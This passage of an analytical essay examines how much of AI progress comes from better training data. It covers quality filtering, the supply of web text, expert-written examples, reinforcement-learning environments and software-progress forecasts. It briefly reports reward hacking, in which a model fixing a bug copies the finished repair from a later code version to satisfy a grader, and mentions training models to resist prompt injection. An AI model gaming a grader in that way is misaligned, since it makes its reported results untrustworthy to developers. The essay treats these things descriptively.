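These results seem to contradict those of Fang and colleagues, but the conditions were very different. RefinedWeb's rules kept 13% of the small sample, or about 87 million tokens, which is less than 0.1 distinct tokens per parameter for a 1-billion-parameter model. Fang and colleagues' largest models had 2 distinct tokens per parameter even with ten epochs. Mohri and colleagues also measured loss, whereas developers usually choose quality filters for their effect on benchmarks, so their comparison probably understates the filters' benefits.

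Unfiltered text also needs much more compute to outperform filtered text when the pool is larger. For the model with 1 billion parameters, it overtook RefinedWeb after about one epoch of a 670-million-token pool, three epochs of a 2-billion-token pool, and ten epochs of a 10-billion-token pool. A pool 15 times larger therefore needed about 150 times as many training tokens. Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that using no filter becomes better than using RefinedWeb's at around 10³⁰ FLOPs. They put the largest current training runs near 5 × 10²⁶, about 2,000 times less. One of their two extrapolations assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, so a 10³⁰ FLOP run would train a 17-trillion-parameter model for about 42 epochs on the whole pool.

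Patel and Han are right that model size affects how much harm poor text does, but this doesn't make filtering useless for models being trained now. The best filter may still get looser well before that point. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) trained over 500 models on web pages ranked by their similarity to benchmark questions. They found that keeping the top 3% was best at 10²⁰ FLOPs, and they project that keeping the top 30% will be best at 10²³. None of these runs repeated any text, so a shortage of text can't be the reason. If the trend continued, keeping the whole pool would be best at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, though simple rules had already been used to filter that pool.

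Their scaling runs stopped at about 10²², so this extends the trend a long way. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a similar experiment with an ordinary quality classifier and finds no clear trend after accounting for noise in the scores. It also suggests that the extrapolation may explain why Mizrahi and colleagues reached a different conclusion.

### Multipliers at different scales

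If filtering helps larger models less, a good filter's compute multiplier should fall as models grow. In the DataComp-LM experiments, the best filters for small models were mostly also the best for models with 6.9 billion parameters. That doesn't show whether the multiplier fell, because the ranking can stay the same while the gaps between filters shrink.

Core scores from those experiments and from Fang and colleagues give a rough idea of the gaps. At 1.4 billion parameters, the quality classifier added 2.7 points. At 7 billion, Fang and colleagues report 44.4 for DCLM-Baseline, 3.1 points more than the 41.3 for a mixture that was 90% RefinedWeb. At 12.6 billion, they don't state RefinedWeb's score in the text, but ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline beat it only with more weight decay, so it must lie between 48.9 and 52.3. That puts RefinedWeb between 2.7 and 6.1 points behind a single epoch of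 DCLM-Baseline. The advantage in points didn't disappear over an 80-fold range of compute.

The multiplier may still have fallen, because each point can correspond to a smaller multiple of compute at a larger scale. Between the runs with 7 billion and 12.6 billion parameters, DCLM-Baseline's score rose by 10.6 points with 3.3 times the compute, or about 6 points per doubling. At that rate, the gap for the largest model corresponds to a multiplier between about 1.35 and 2, compared with about 1.9 for the model with 1.4 billion parameters. This estimate is rough because the two larger runs used different training software.

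Mizrahi and colleagues have better evidence, since they fitted a scaling curve for each corpus. Their selection needed 1.8 times less compute than DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 times less than the unfiltered pool, which implies that DCLM-Baseline needed about 2.6 times less than the pool. Their selection stayed ahead from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs. The gain varied much more between tests than between scales. On a second pool, their selection reduced the compute needed by a factor of 10.4 on ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions, and 1.8 on Winogrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to.

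None of these studies reaches the scale of the largest models. Their results up to about 10²² FLOPs are more consistent with a roughly constant multiplier than with a rapidly shrinking one. Patel and Han's own comparison of corpora stopped well short of that scale.

### Why cheaper models need more text

Developers also have to pay to run a finished model, at about 2N operations per token, so they often train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. This is called overtraining.

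A smaller model needs more text to reach the same loss as a larger one, and the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted for C4 give a rough estimate of how much. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens takes 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs to train. By their formula, a model half that size reaches the same loss with 3.5 trillion distinct tokens, 2.5 times as many. Training it takes 7.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, or 25% more, but every token that users read or write takes half as many operations. These savings exceed the extra training compute after about 2.1 trillion tokens of use, so the smaller model uses less compute overall for any popular product.

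Developers now train on far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio of 20. Mohri and colleagues based their projection on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, which used 600. At that ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters trains on 60 trillion tokens, or about 16 epochs of DCLM-Baseline. At the Chinchilla ratio, it would train on 2 trillion tokens, which is less than one epoch.

These counts understate the shortage, because much of a large filtered corpus already repeats itself. Fang and colleagues found that 33% of a DCLM-Baseline sample was near-duplicates. When they built the same kind of corpus from 20 times as much of the crawl, the figure was 83%. Experiments on small samples therefore tend to overestimate how much new text a bigger crawl will supply.

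Overtraining makes repetition somewhat less harmful, as both Fang and colleagues and Chai and Xiong observed, but this doesn't make up for the additional demand for data. With compute fixed, going from 20 to 300 tokens per parameter takes 3.9 times as many training tokens, while Chai and Xiong's half-value point rises only 1.9-fold.

Longer training also reduces the advantage of selected text over unfiltered text. In Mizrahi and colleagues' experiments, 7-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens averaged 62.3% with the selected text and 56.0% with the unfiltered pool. After 1.4 trillion tokens, the averages were 66.5% and 63.3%, so the lead fell from 6.3 points to 3.2. Still, the short run on selected text scored only one point below the long run on unfiltered text, which used ten times the compute.

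### Could better data steepen the scaling curve?

A filter with the same multiplier at every scale shifts the scaling curve without changing its slope. The multiplier might instead grow with compute, as it did for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Each further increase in compute would then improve the model more than it does today.

Error normally falls as a power of the number of training examples, so halving it takes many times more data. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed in theory that pruning the dataset (discarding the least useful examples) can make error fall much faster than a power law, possibly exponentially. The researchers then observed faster than power-law scaling in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet.

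This depends on a very good ranking of the examples, one that gives the right order in which to discard them for whatever dataset size the developer wants. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ranking methods on ImageNet and concluded that finding good ones was an important open problem. They added a method that takes little compute, needs no labels and matched the best methods that use them. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example can't beat the power law when they keep 30% or less of the data, because performance drops sharply. The theory predicts the largest gains in that range, and DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu both keep a share of the data that falls within it.

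Pruning is attractive when the pool of examples grows along with the training run, because a developer can then filter more strictly as runs get larger and train on better examples. For language models trained on web text, compute grows much faster than the pool, so the developer has to filter less strictly or repeat more data. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend looser filters for larger runs, as one would expect in that case. Their fairly steady lead over three orders of magnitude of compute seems to reflect a shift in the scaling curve rather than a steeper slope.

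## The supply of human text and what could supplement it

Loosening a filter adds training data only if there is more text to let in, and nobody knows exactly how much there is. The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who predicted in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) that language models would use up high-quality text by 2024. Their 2024 revision moved the most likely date to 2028, and writers still quoted its figures in late 2026.

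### Counting the stock

The estimate starts from the size of Google's index, which Villalobos and colleagues put at about 250 billion pages. In Common Crawl, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index holds roughly

250 × 10⁹ × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 × 10¹²

tokens. The researchers draw each quantity from a range instead of using single values, and get a median of 510 trillion. For the whole web, including private platforms, they start from the text that people upload each year (180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024), scale it by the number of internet users in other years, and add up the years.

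| Stock | Trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images (text equivalent) | 300 | – |
| Video (text equivalent) | 1,350 | – |

They then adjust the figure for the indexed web to account for data quality and repetition. Based on filtering experiments, they assume that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance, and that training on a corpus repeatedly can make it worth up to 5 times its size. Using 20% and a factor of 3, their central estimate of the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

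The blogger willdepue writes in *A Stargate for Data* that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text. That figure includes repeated passes over the same text, and the amount of distinct text is closer to 100 trillion tokens.

The stock also depends on how good the text has to be. DCLM-Baseline, which was filtered from Common Crawl, has 3.8 trillion tokens. If the rest of the indexed web resembles Common Crawl, the same filter would keep about 15 trillion tokens from the whole indexed web (3.8 × 510/130). A developer who uses only text that passes this filter will run short much sooner than one who accepts a fifth of the web.

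Common Crawl misses some text even from pages it visits. It used to cut off PDF files at 1 megabyte. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) examines a corpus of PDFs and finds that this limit affected 23% of the documents, which held 63% of the text. Common Crawl raised the limit to 5 megabytes in March 2025, but that would still truncate documents holding 30% of the text. Long reports and books are the most likely to be truncated, so better crawling could add more good text than one would expect from the number of affected files.

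### When demand reaches the stock

Villalobos and colleagues project demand in two ways. The first extrapolates the training sets of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, which grew 2.4-fold a year. The largest had around 10 trillion tokens in 2024, so at this rate they reach 300 trillion after 3.9 years. The second starts from projected compute. Combining C = 6ND with the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives

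D = √(20C/6)

which is about 400 trillion tokens for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. Averaging the two projections gives the median of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Overtraining brings the date forward. Five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters takes √5, or 2.2, times as much text for the same compute, and moves the date to 2027. A hundred times the ratio would have moved it to 2025.

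The 2022 version of the forecast was too low. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text because it assumed that developers would need books and papers for about half of their corpus. Experiments then showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated sources, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also showed that models could train on the same text more than once with little loss in performance, which raised it by another factor of 2 to 5.

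Published token counts kept up with the projection at first but later fell behind it. Tramel, in *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, lists 15.6 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Growth of 2.4× a year would bring that to 37 trillion by July 2025. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three training stages that add up to roughly 36 trillion. By mid-2026, the same trend would give about 90 trillion, but the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was trained on 28.5 trillion.

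Open models have therefore fallen behind the trend. This could be because good text is getting scarce, or because developers now spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning. The largest closed models could still be on the trend, but their developers don't publish token counts. Published counts overstate the use of human text when they include synthetic text, as Qwen3's does.

### Running out of text and running out of selection

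The forecast concerns new text, which matters most for the largest training runs. Developers can also run out of ways to select better data from existing text, and this affects small runs too. Patel and Han's runs were too short to use up any corpus, and their 12× gain came mostly from better selection within the same Common Crawl. They call this "consumption of a finite stock".

Selecting better web pages has a limit, because each stricter cut improves the average page by less and shrinks the supply of text. Suppose, as a simple model, that the usefulness of pages follows a bell curve and a filter ranks them perfectly. The best 10% of pages are then on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean of the whole crawl, the best 1% are 2.67 above it, and the best 0.1% are 3.37 above it. The first tenfold cut gains 1.75 standard deviations, the second 0.91 and the third 0.70, and each keeps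 only a tenth of the remaining text.

Filters rank pages imperfectly, so developers can also gain by making them more accurate. If a filter's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with usefulness, keeping the top 10% of pages raises average usefulness by only 0.88 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.7 increases this to 1.23, but even a perfect filter would reach only 1.75 unless it kept a smaller share of the text. More text also helps, because a developer with ten times as many pages can keep the best 1% instead of the best 10% and still have the same number of tokens.

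It isn't clear how close developers are to this limit. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues dismissed data selection as a way around the shortage because its measured gains were modest. DCLM-Baseline and its successors then improved on older corpora by 3× or more, so this dismissal was premature. Patel and Han see no particular reason why synthetic data can't take over once the gains from curation end.

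### Private and licensed text

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. It would also violate users' privacy, and rival companies control different parts of the text. Most of it is probably lower in quality than ordinary web text.

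Developers can more easily buy text from publishers. *AI 시대 가장 비싼 데이터는 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean overview of data prices, lists reported payments of $60 million a year from Google to Reddit and up to $250 million over five years from OpenAI to News Corp. Free access is also shrinking. About 79% of large news sites now block AI companies' crawlers, according to Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026).

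Books are good text, but there are too few of them to change the total much. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit, or about $3,000 a book, which implies around 500,000 books. If each has 100,000 words, they total about 60 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of Qwen3's training text. A settlement isn't a market price, so the sum doesn't show what Anthropic thought the text was worth. A collection this size could still matter in the final stage of training, where developers use small amounts of their best text. But the prices of these deals don't measure how much compute the text saves. Measuring that would take a pair of training runs, one with the text and one without, as in the filtering experiments.

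### Images, video and recordings

The estimates for images and video assume that one image, or one second of video, is worth about 30 tokens of text. Even then, Villalobos and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough of either to prevent a shortage. Scientific data such as genome sequences is far more plentiful, but it is unclear how much a model learns about language or reasoning from it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found some benefit from training on equal parts text and other media, but there is no established way to calculate how much compute a given amount of video saves.

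Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* points out that there is no public stock of robot data comparable to web text. Developers have to record demonstrations, often by filming a person steering a robot arm through a task. Lee quotes a vendor's price of $80 to $150 an hour just for collecting data for humanoid robots.

### Examples written by experts

Paying people to write ordinary text would be prohibitively expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

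Experts cost more. Lee reports rates of $75 to over $200 an hour from Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers. An expert writing 40 words a minute without a pause would produce about 3,000 tokens an hour. Willdepue estimated in July 2026 that developers pay outside data vendors roughly $7 billion a year. If they spent all of that on expert writing at $100 an hour, they would get 210 billion tokens, about 0.6% of Qwen3's corpus.

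Such text therefore has to be much more useful per token than web text. It can be, because it covers work that people rarely describe in public. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel describes job listings for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. As with worked tax returns, the compute multiplier of such examples could be huge for one task and close to 1 for most others, but no public experiment has measured either multiplier.

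### Reinforcement-learning environments

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The model acts in an environment, which is software such as a copy of Excel or a code repository. A task combines an environment with an instruction and a way to grade the result. For example, the instruction might be to fix a bug, and the grader might run the program's tests.

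Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, say developers mostly use environments for reinforcement learning, but also for benchmarks and for producing successful attempts that a model can imitate. The last use directly produces training text. Patel argues that reinforcement learning in general is a kind of synthetic data generation that uses compute and a grader to find good examples.

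Most training tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though a few cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. One company estimates that training on one task takes about $2,400 of compute, so compute is usually the larger expense. $1 billion buys between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, and at that rate, training on them would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion.

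Poorly chosen tasks waste this compute. The model learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. With a success rate of 2%, the chance that 64 attempts include at least one success is

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%

With a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of a usable comparison is 6%. A developer with tasks of the first kind gets one about twelve times as often for the same compute. Choosing better tasks can have a compute multiplier, as choosing better web pages can, but the multiplier shrinks as the model improves and the tasks become too easy. Barber and Denain's interviewees want a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, and one suggested discarding tasks once the rate reaches about 70%.

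Graders can also reward cheating. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up the finished repair in a later version of the code. The interviewees consistently named this problem, called reward hacking, as a top concern. They also found it hard to produce more tasks without lowering quality, and one complained that many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful.

The best public sign that this kind of training works comes from OpenAI. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. Because OpenAI also increased the compute and presumably improved its methods, this progress doesn't isolate the value of the tasks.

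How far the skills transfer is also uncertain. Chetan Rane of Scale AI said there is proof of some generalization but it has "fundamental limitations" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others.

Spending on experts and environments is large and growing, though small next to spending on compute:

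| Who | Spending | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | over $1 billion discussed for the year from September 2025, environments only | The Information, in Barber and Denain |
| OpenAI | about $1 billion planned for 2025 and $8 billion for 2030, experts and environments | ForkLog |
| All developers | about $7 billion a year to outside vendors, July 2026 | willdepue |
| Six largest Chinese developers | about $500 million a year to US data-labelling firms, November 2026 | Forbes, in EconoTimes |
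| OpenAI, for comparison | about $19 billion projected for research compute in 2026 | Barber and Denain |

Willdepue expects spending on data to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require it to almost double every year from $7 billion. Andrew Ho also expects developers to spend more than $100 billion in the coming years, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. Ho left OpenAI to sell specialised datasets, so he stands to profit from that spending.

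### Learning more from the same text

The simplest response to a shortage is to train a larger model on the same text, but this only goes so far. In the Chinchilla law, the published exponents are α = 0.34 for the parameter term and β = 0.28 for the data term. When a developer balances parameters and tokens for a given amount of compute, the parameter term is β/α, or 0.82, times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the parameter term, so the avoidable part of the loss would fall from 1.82 to 1 in units of the data term. A balanced run could match that by using

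1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues reach a similar result, and estimate that growing models on a fixed corpus is worth at most about two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for better methods by fixing the corpus at only 200 million tokens of web text and letting compute grow. With standard settings, more epochs and parameters soon stopped helping because the models memorised the text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

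Stronger weight decay fixed this, though the largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With it, loss fell steadily as models grew, following 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The constant, 3.43, is the loss this method would approach with an infinitely large model.

The researchers then trained ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are averaged. Each model was trained on the same text, but with a different random starting point and data order. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the projected limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that each model learns different patterns in the text.

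| Method | Lowest loss | Projected data saving | Saving with models they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.75 | 1× | 1× |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29× | 2.09× |
| Weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17× | 3.75× |

The savings show how many times more text the standard method would need to reach the same loss. The 3.75× figure is safer than the projected ones because it comes from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, while the projections assume infinitely large models and, in the last row, infinitely many of them.

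An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but its knowledge can be transferred to a smaller model. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. More surprisingly, a model trained on real text mixed with text from one model of the same size outperformed the model that generated the text. The real text probably matters here, as it does in the experiments on model collapse.

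In a test closer to current practice, they continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on all 73 billion. They report this as a 17.5-fold data saving. But the 73-billion-token run used its original settings. Smaller batches and repeated data alone raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, and better settings would presumably have helped the 73-billion-token run too.

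These methods save text by using much more compute. If each of the five models made 16 passes over the data, as the researchers' tuning rule suggests, the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. That is about 11,000 times the 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs that a Chinchilla-style run on the same 200 million tokens takes. The method's compute multiplier is therefore probably below 1 when new text is easy to get.

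When text is scarce, a training method that gets better results from the same corpus produces a real gain, and that gain counts as algorithmic. Only the method changes, so the improvement is in data efficiency rather than data quality, even if a shortage of text was the reason for inventing the method.

Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, less than a twenty-thousandth of Qwen3's corpus. Their scaling laws suggest that the saving persists with more text, but the compute required would become impractical. At the same ratio of parameters to tokens, even a single model trained on all the usable public web (about 100 trillion tokens) would need about 700 trillion parameters. Training it for eight passes over that text would take around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOPs, thousands of times more than the largest current run. The full method therefore suits scarce collections, such as good mathematics,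 better than the whole web. Strong weight decay is much easier to adopt, and later work by Lovelace and colleagues confirms that it makes repetition less harmful.

### Whether models can make their own data

Patel argues that progress has come mainly from more and better data, and that models have hardly become better at learning from a given amount. He estimates that people hear and read about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Qwen3 trained on 180,000 times as many tokens as a person takes in, and the top of his range is up to a million times as many. The 5-fold saving that Kim and colleagues project would hardly reduce this gap. Patel thinks reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for data either, because a model must already have some chance of finding the right answer before a grader can reward it, and giving it that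 chance takes examples from hundreds of experts for each skill.

He also notes that open models trail the leading closed ones by only about four months. He thinks this is because followers can copy data by querying a public model, but can't copy training tricks that way. But if a better optimizer made the leading model more capable, followers who trained on its answers would still gain some of that capability. Fast copying is therefore weak evidence that the progress originally came from better data.

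The opposite view is that models can increasingly write their own tasks. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents the case made by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and others. In mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers, a model can write its own problems and train on solutions that pass. AI research involves a lot of code, so models could automate much of it early and then look for learning methods that need less data. Davidson thinks such methods must be possible, since people already learn from so little data.

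Tom Reed, formerly of the research centre GovAI, replies that much of the knowledge needed even for AI research isn't written down, or depends on experiments nobody has run. If developers recorded every employee at the chipmaker TSMC, he says, they would need months of recordings before they could start training, and the first attempt would probably fail. Andrew Ho raises a related problem with recordings of ordinary office work. They show one good way to do a job but not whether the alternatives would have turned out well, so it is hard to build a grader from them.

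Both sides can be right about different kinds of work. When a program can easily check the answers, a model can use compute to generate useful data, and people only need to supply enough problems and examples to get it started. For other work, people still have to judge the results. The two sides mainly disagree about whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work, and the evidence is mixed. Rising payments to data vendors suggest that models can't yet replace outside experts, although developers would also buy more expert data if each example had become more useful.

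## What the data share means for extrapolated software progress

Forecasts of AI progress often multiply training compute by software efficiency to get "effective compute", then extrapolate the product. The result can depend heavily on the rate of software progress. Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of artificial general intelligence, whose median date of around 2050 may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

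Most forecasts that extrapolate software progress use a single rate, such as 3× a year. But the gains from better data and better model design can run out for different reasons and at different times.

### Two trends behind one rate

Let A be software efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. If the gains from data and model design multiply, their logarithms add:

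growth of ln A = g(data) + g(model)

At 3× a year, the sum is ln 3, or about 1.10, and compute needs halve every 12 × ln 2 / ln 3 = 7.6 months. Past values of A determine only this sum, so a rate of 3× is equally consistent with a data share of 11% and a share of two thirds, the estimates from the two main attempts to divide the total. Forecasts based on these two shares differ only once one of the terms slows down.

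If data supplied a share s of past progress and then stopped improving, efficiency would grow by a factor of 3^(1−s) a year. A share of two thirds gives 1.44× a year, and a share of 11% gives 2.66×, which is hard to distinguish from 3×.

Data gains might also fade gradually. With a share of two thirds, data now adds 0.73 a year to ln A. If that contribution halves every two years, all future data gains together add

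0.73 × 2 / ln 2 ≈ 2.1

which corresponds to a factor of about 8. At the old pace, data would have delivered the same gain in under three years. The table compares the cases (all of this is arithmetic from the assumed 3×).

| Data's past share | Future data gains | Yearly rate | Halving time | Gain over five years | Years to a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | continue | 3× | 7.6 months | 243× | 4.2 |
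| 11% | stop | 2.66× | 8.5 months | 133× | 4.7 |
| two thirds | halve every two years | 2.7× in year one, 1.7× in year five | lengthens towards 22.7 months | 36× | 7.3 |
| two thirds | stop | 1.44× | 22.7 months | 6.2× | 12.6 |

A gradual slowdown would be hard to notice. In the fading case, efficiency still doubles in the third year, and a rate of 2× a year lies inside the 95% interval of the main perplexity estimate. Faster growth in compute could also hide the slowdown. For example, OpenAI's loss on its own code fell faster in 2026, but that series doesn't separate the effects of data and compute.

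The slowdown matters less if compute keeps growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. If compute grows 4.5× a year, effective compute grows 13.5× a year when software improves 3× a year, and 6.5× when it improves 1.44×. On a logarithmic scale, growth is 28% slower in the second case. Capability scores have risen roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so progress in capabilities would slow by about the same amount. If compute stays fixed and software alone drives progress, the slowdown is two thirds.

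### What the two terms leave out

The equation assumes that a better corpus and a better recipe help independently. In Patel and Han's crossed experiment, the joint gain was well below what independent gains would produce. If the shortfall is real, data's share is 52% or 92%, depending on which upgrade comes first. Removing the data gains from a rate of 3× a year then leaves 1.69× or 1.09×, respectively. Forecasters need to know how much the next recipe will add to a modern corpus, which could be much less than past recipes added to old corpora.

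The model term also contains more than one trend, because some design changes improve efficiency only as training runs grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares two readings of Gundlach and colleagues' results. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with the historical growth in compute, but about every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Most of the 155× gain at fixed compute came from the switch to the Transformer. If holding compute fixed also halved the logarithmic growth rate behind the 1.44×, that figure would fall to about 1.2× a year. The same essay points out that scale dependence could also raise expectations for software progress, since larger runs may reveal useful algorithms that nobody could have found with smaller ones.

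Post-training needs a separate term, but there is little evidence for estimating it. Ho lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10× on science and mathematics benchmarks, and a figure of 3× a year that Anthropic called informal and did not justify. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to fit a reliable trend. Splitting these gains between data and algorithms would be difficult anyway, because reinforcement learning needs both a training method and a supply of good tasks.

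New sources of data could also renew data's contribution to progress. The fading curve describes the gains from one source, but the historical trend may be the sum of several such curves, as developers moved from filtering to rewriting and then to expert examples and environments. If each new source gave a total gain of 8×, developers would need another one about every three years to keep data contributing at its old rate. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks something like this happened in 2025, when the shortage of good internet text slowed progress but reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. Ho, writing in early 2026, also notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

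### Automating the search for better data

AI systems already do some AI research, and many forecasts are about what would happen if AI did nearly all of it. Research on data might speed up more than other kinds at first. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has noted that many past improvements in pretraining corpora look like something automated researchers could find by trial and error. They could train models on different selections of text and keep whichever works best.

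Testing a data filter on a small model takes little compute. The smallest runs in the DataComp-LM experiments took 26 H100 hours each, so a cluster of 10,000 H100s could test about 9,000 filters a day. But testing so many would make random errors a larger problem. If all 9,000 filters were equally good and each score had a random error of half a point, the top-scoring filter would look almost 2 points better than it is. At 3 points per doubling of compute, that error would look like a compute saving of about 1.5×. Researchers would have to retest the best candidates on larger models and new benchmarks.

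Faster testing also doesn't add text to a finite web crawl. Suppose automation makes all research ten times faster, so that ten years of progress take one year. Extrapolating 3× a year gives a gain of about 59,000×. If data supplied two thirds of past progress and its gains fade as in the table, the gain is about 300×, which is 39× from model design multiplied by less than 8× from data. Automation makes the data gains arrive sooner but doesn't raise their total, so most of the extra progress has to come from model design.

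Ho suggests that a shortage of training compute may limit data improvements less than algorithmic ones. Scale-dependent algorithms need larger training runs to be useful, so a shortage could hold back progress however many automated researchers there are. If data is less affected, better environments for reinforcement learning might be enough to sustain rapid progress. Ho doesn't know how far this could go, and he adds that data improvements could also depend on scale.

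Environments may also take more compute to test than filters do. The essay on scale-dependent algorithms cites several studies in which reinforcement learning on small models levelled off far lower than on large ones. Automated researchers might therefore need large models to judge whether an environment is useful, which would bring back much of the compute bottleneck.

The prospects for further progress from better data are best where programs can check the answers. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, still expects superhuman AI in fields like formal mathematics and parts of programming. In those fields, the contribution from data may have no obvious limit.

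### Expertise that takes time to collect

For most other work, the data has to come from people. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI developers. He told the newsletter Transformer that human expertise is a severe bottleneck. For example, his company trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Designing the training tasks takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and the number available to hire is limited. He says a company that tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

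Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the right data doesn't exist for most tasks. The web contains a lot of advice about negotiating or running a company, but hardly any complete records of people doing it. He compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. If there is no data to learn from, a learning method that needs a thousand times less data doesn't help. Programming is an exception because the code is itself the work.

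Reed also doubts that models can simulate what is missing. Checking whether a simulated exercise teaches a skill requires some way to judge real success. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs. Some information, such as which of two products customers will buy, appears only when people act. Reed concludes that AI systems will have to learn most skills by working in the economy, a slow process.

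Davidson gave a detailed reply in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He expects automated researchers to start by inventing learning methods that need as little data as people do. Such methods tend to transfer between fields even when trained models don't. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, and the Transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound. Once AI has a good method, collecting data becomes much easier. If 1,000 people in a given job recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. On whether companies would pay for this, he told the publication Transformer that "the market economy will find a way".

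Recordings could answer Reed's objection for jobs that many people already do and whose results show quickly. They help less where success takes years to show, or where a company refuses to share what its staff know. Davidson takes such refusals seriously but thinks competition would eventually overcome them.

His examples of transfer also come from fields where data was available. AlphaZero could generate unlimited games of Go and see who won, and image models had large collections of images. These examples show that one method can work in many such fields, but not whether it would work where data is unavailable. Reed argues that nobody could choose a good general learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Davidson thinks a wide range of digital tasks, plus a few real ones, would be enough.

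Data's share of past progress matters to this disagreement because Davidson's scenario relies on large advances in learning methods. The more of the past gain came from data, the weaker the record of such advances. Reed makes this point, citing Ho and Millidge. Davidson acknowledges that it's unclear how much less data language models need now than they used to, and says that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

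### The human-quality ceiling

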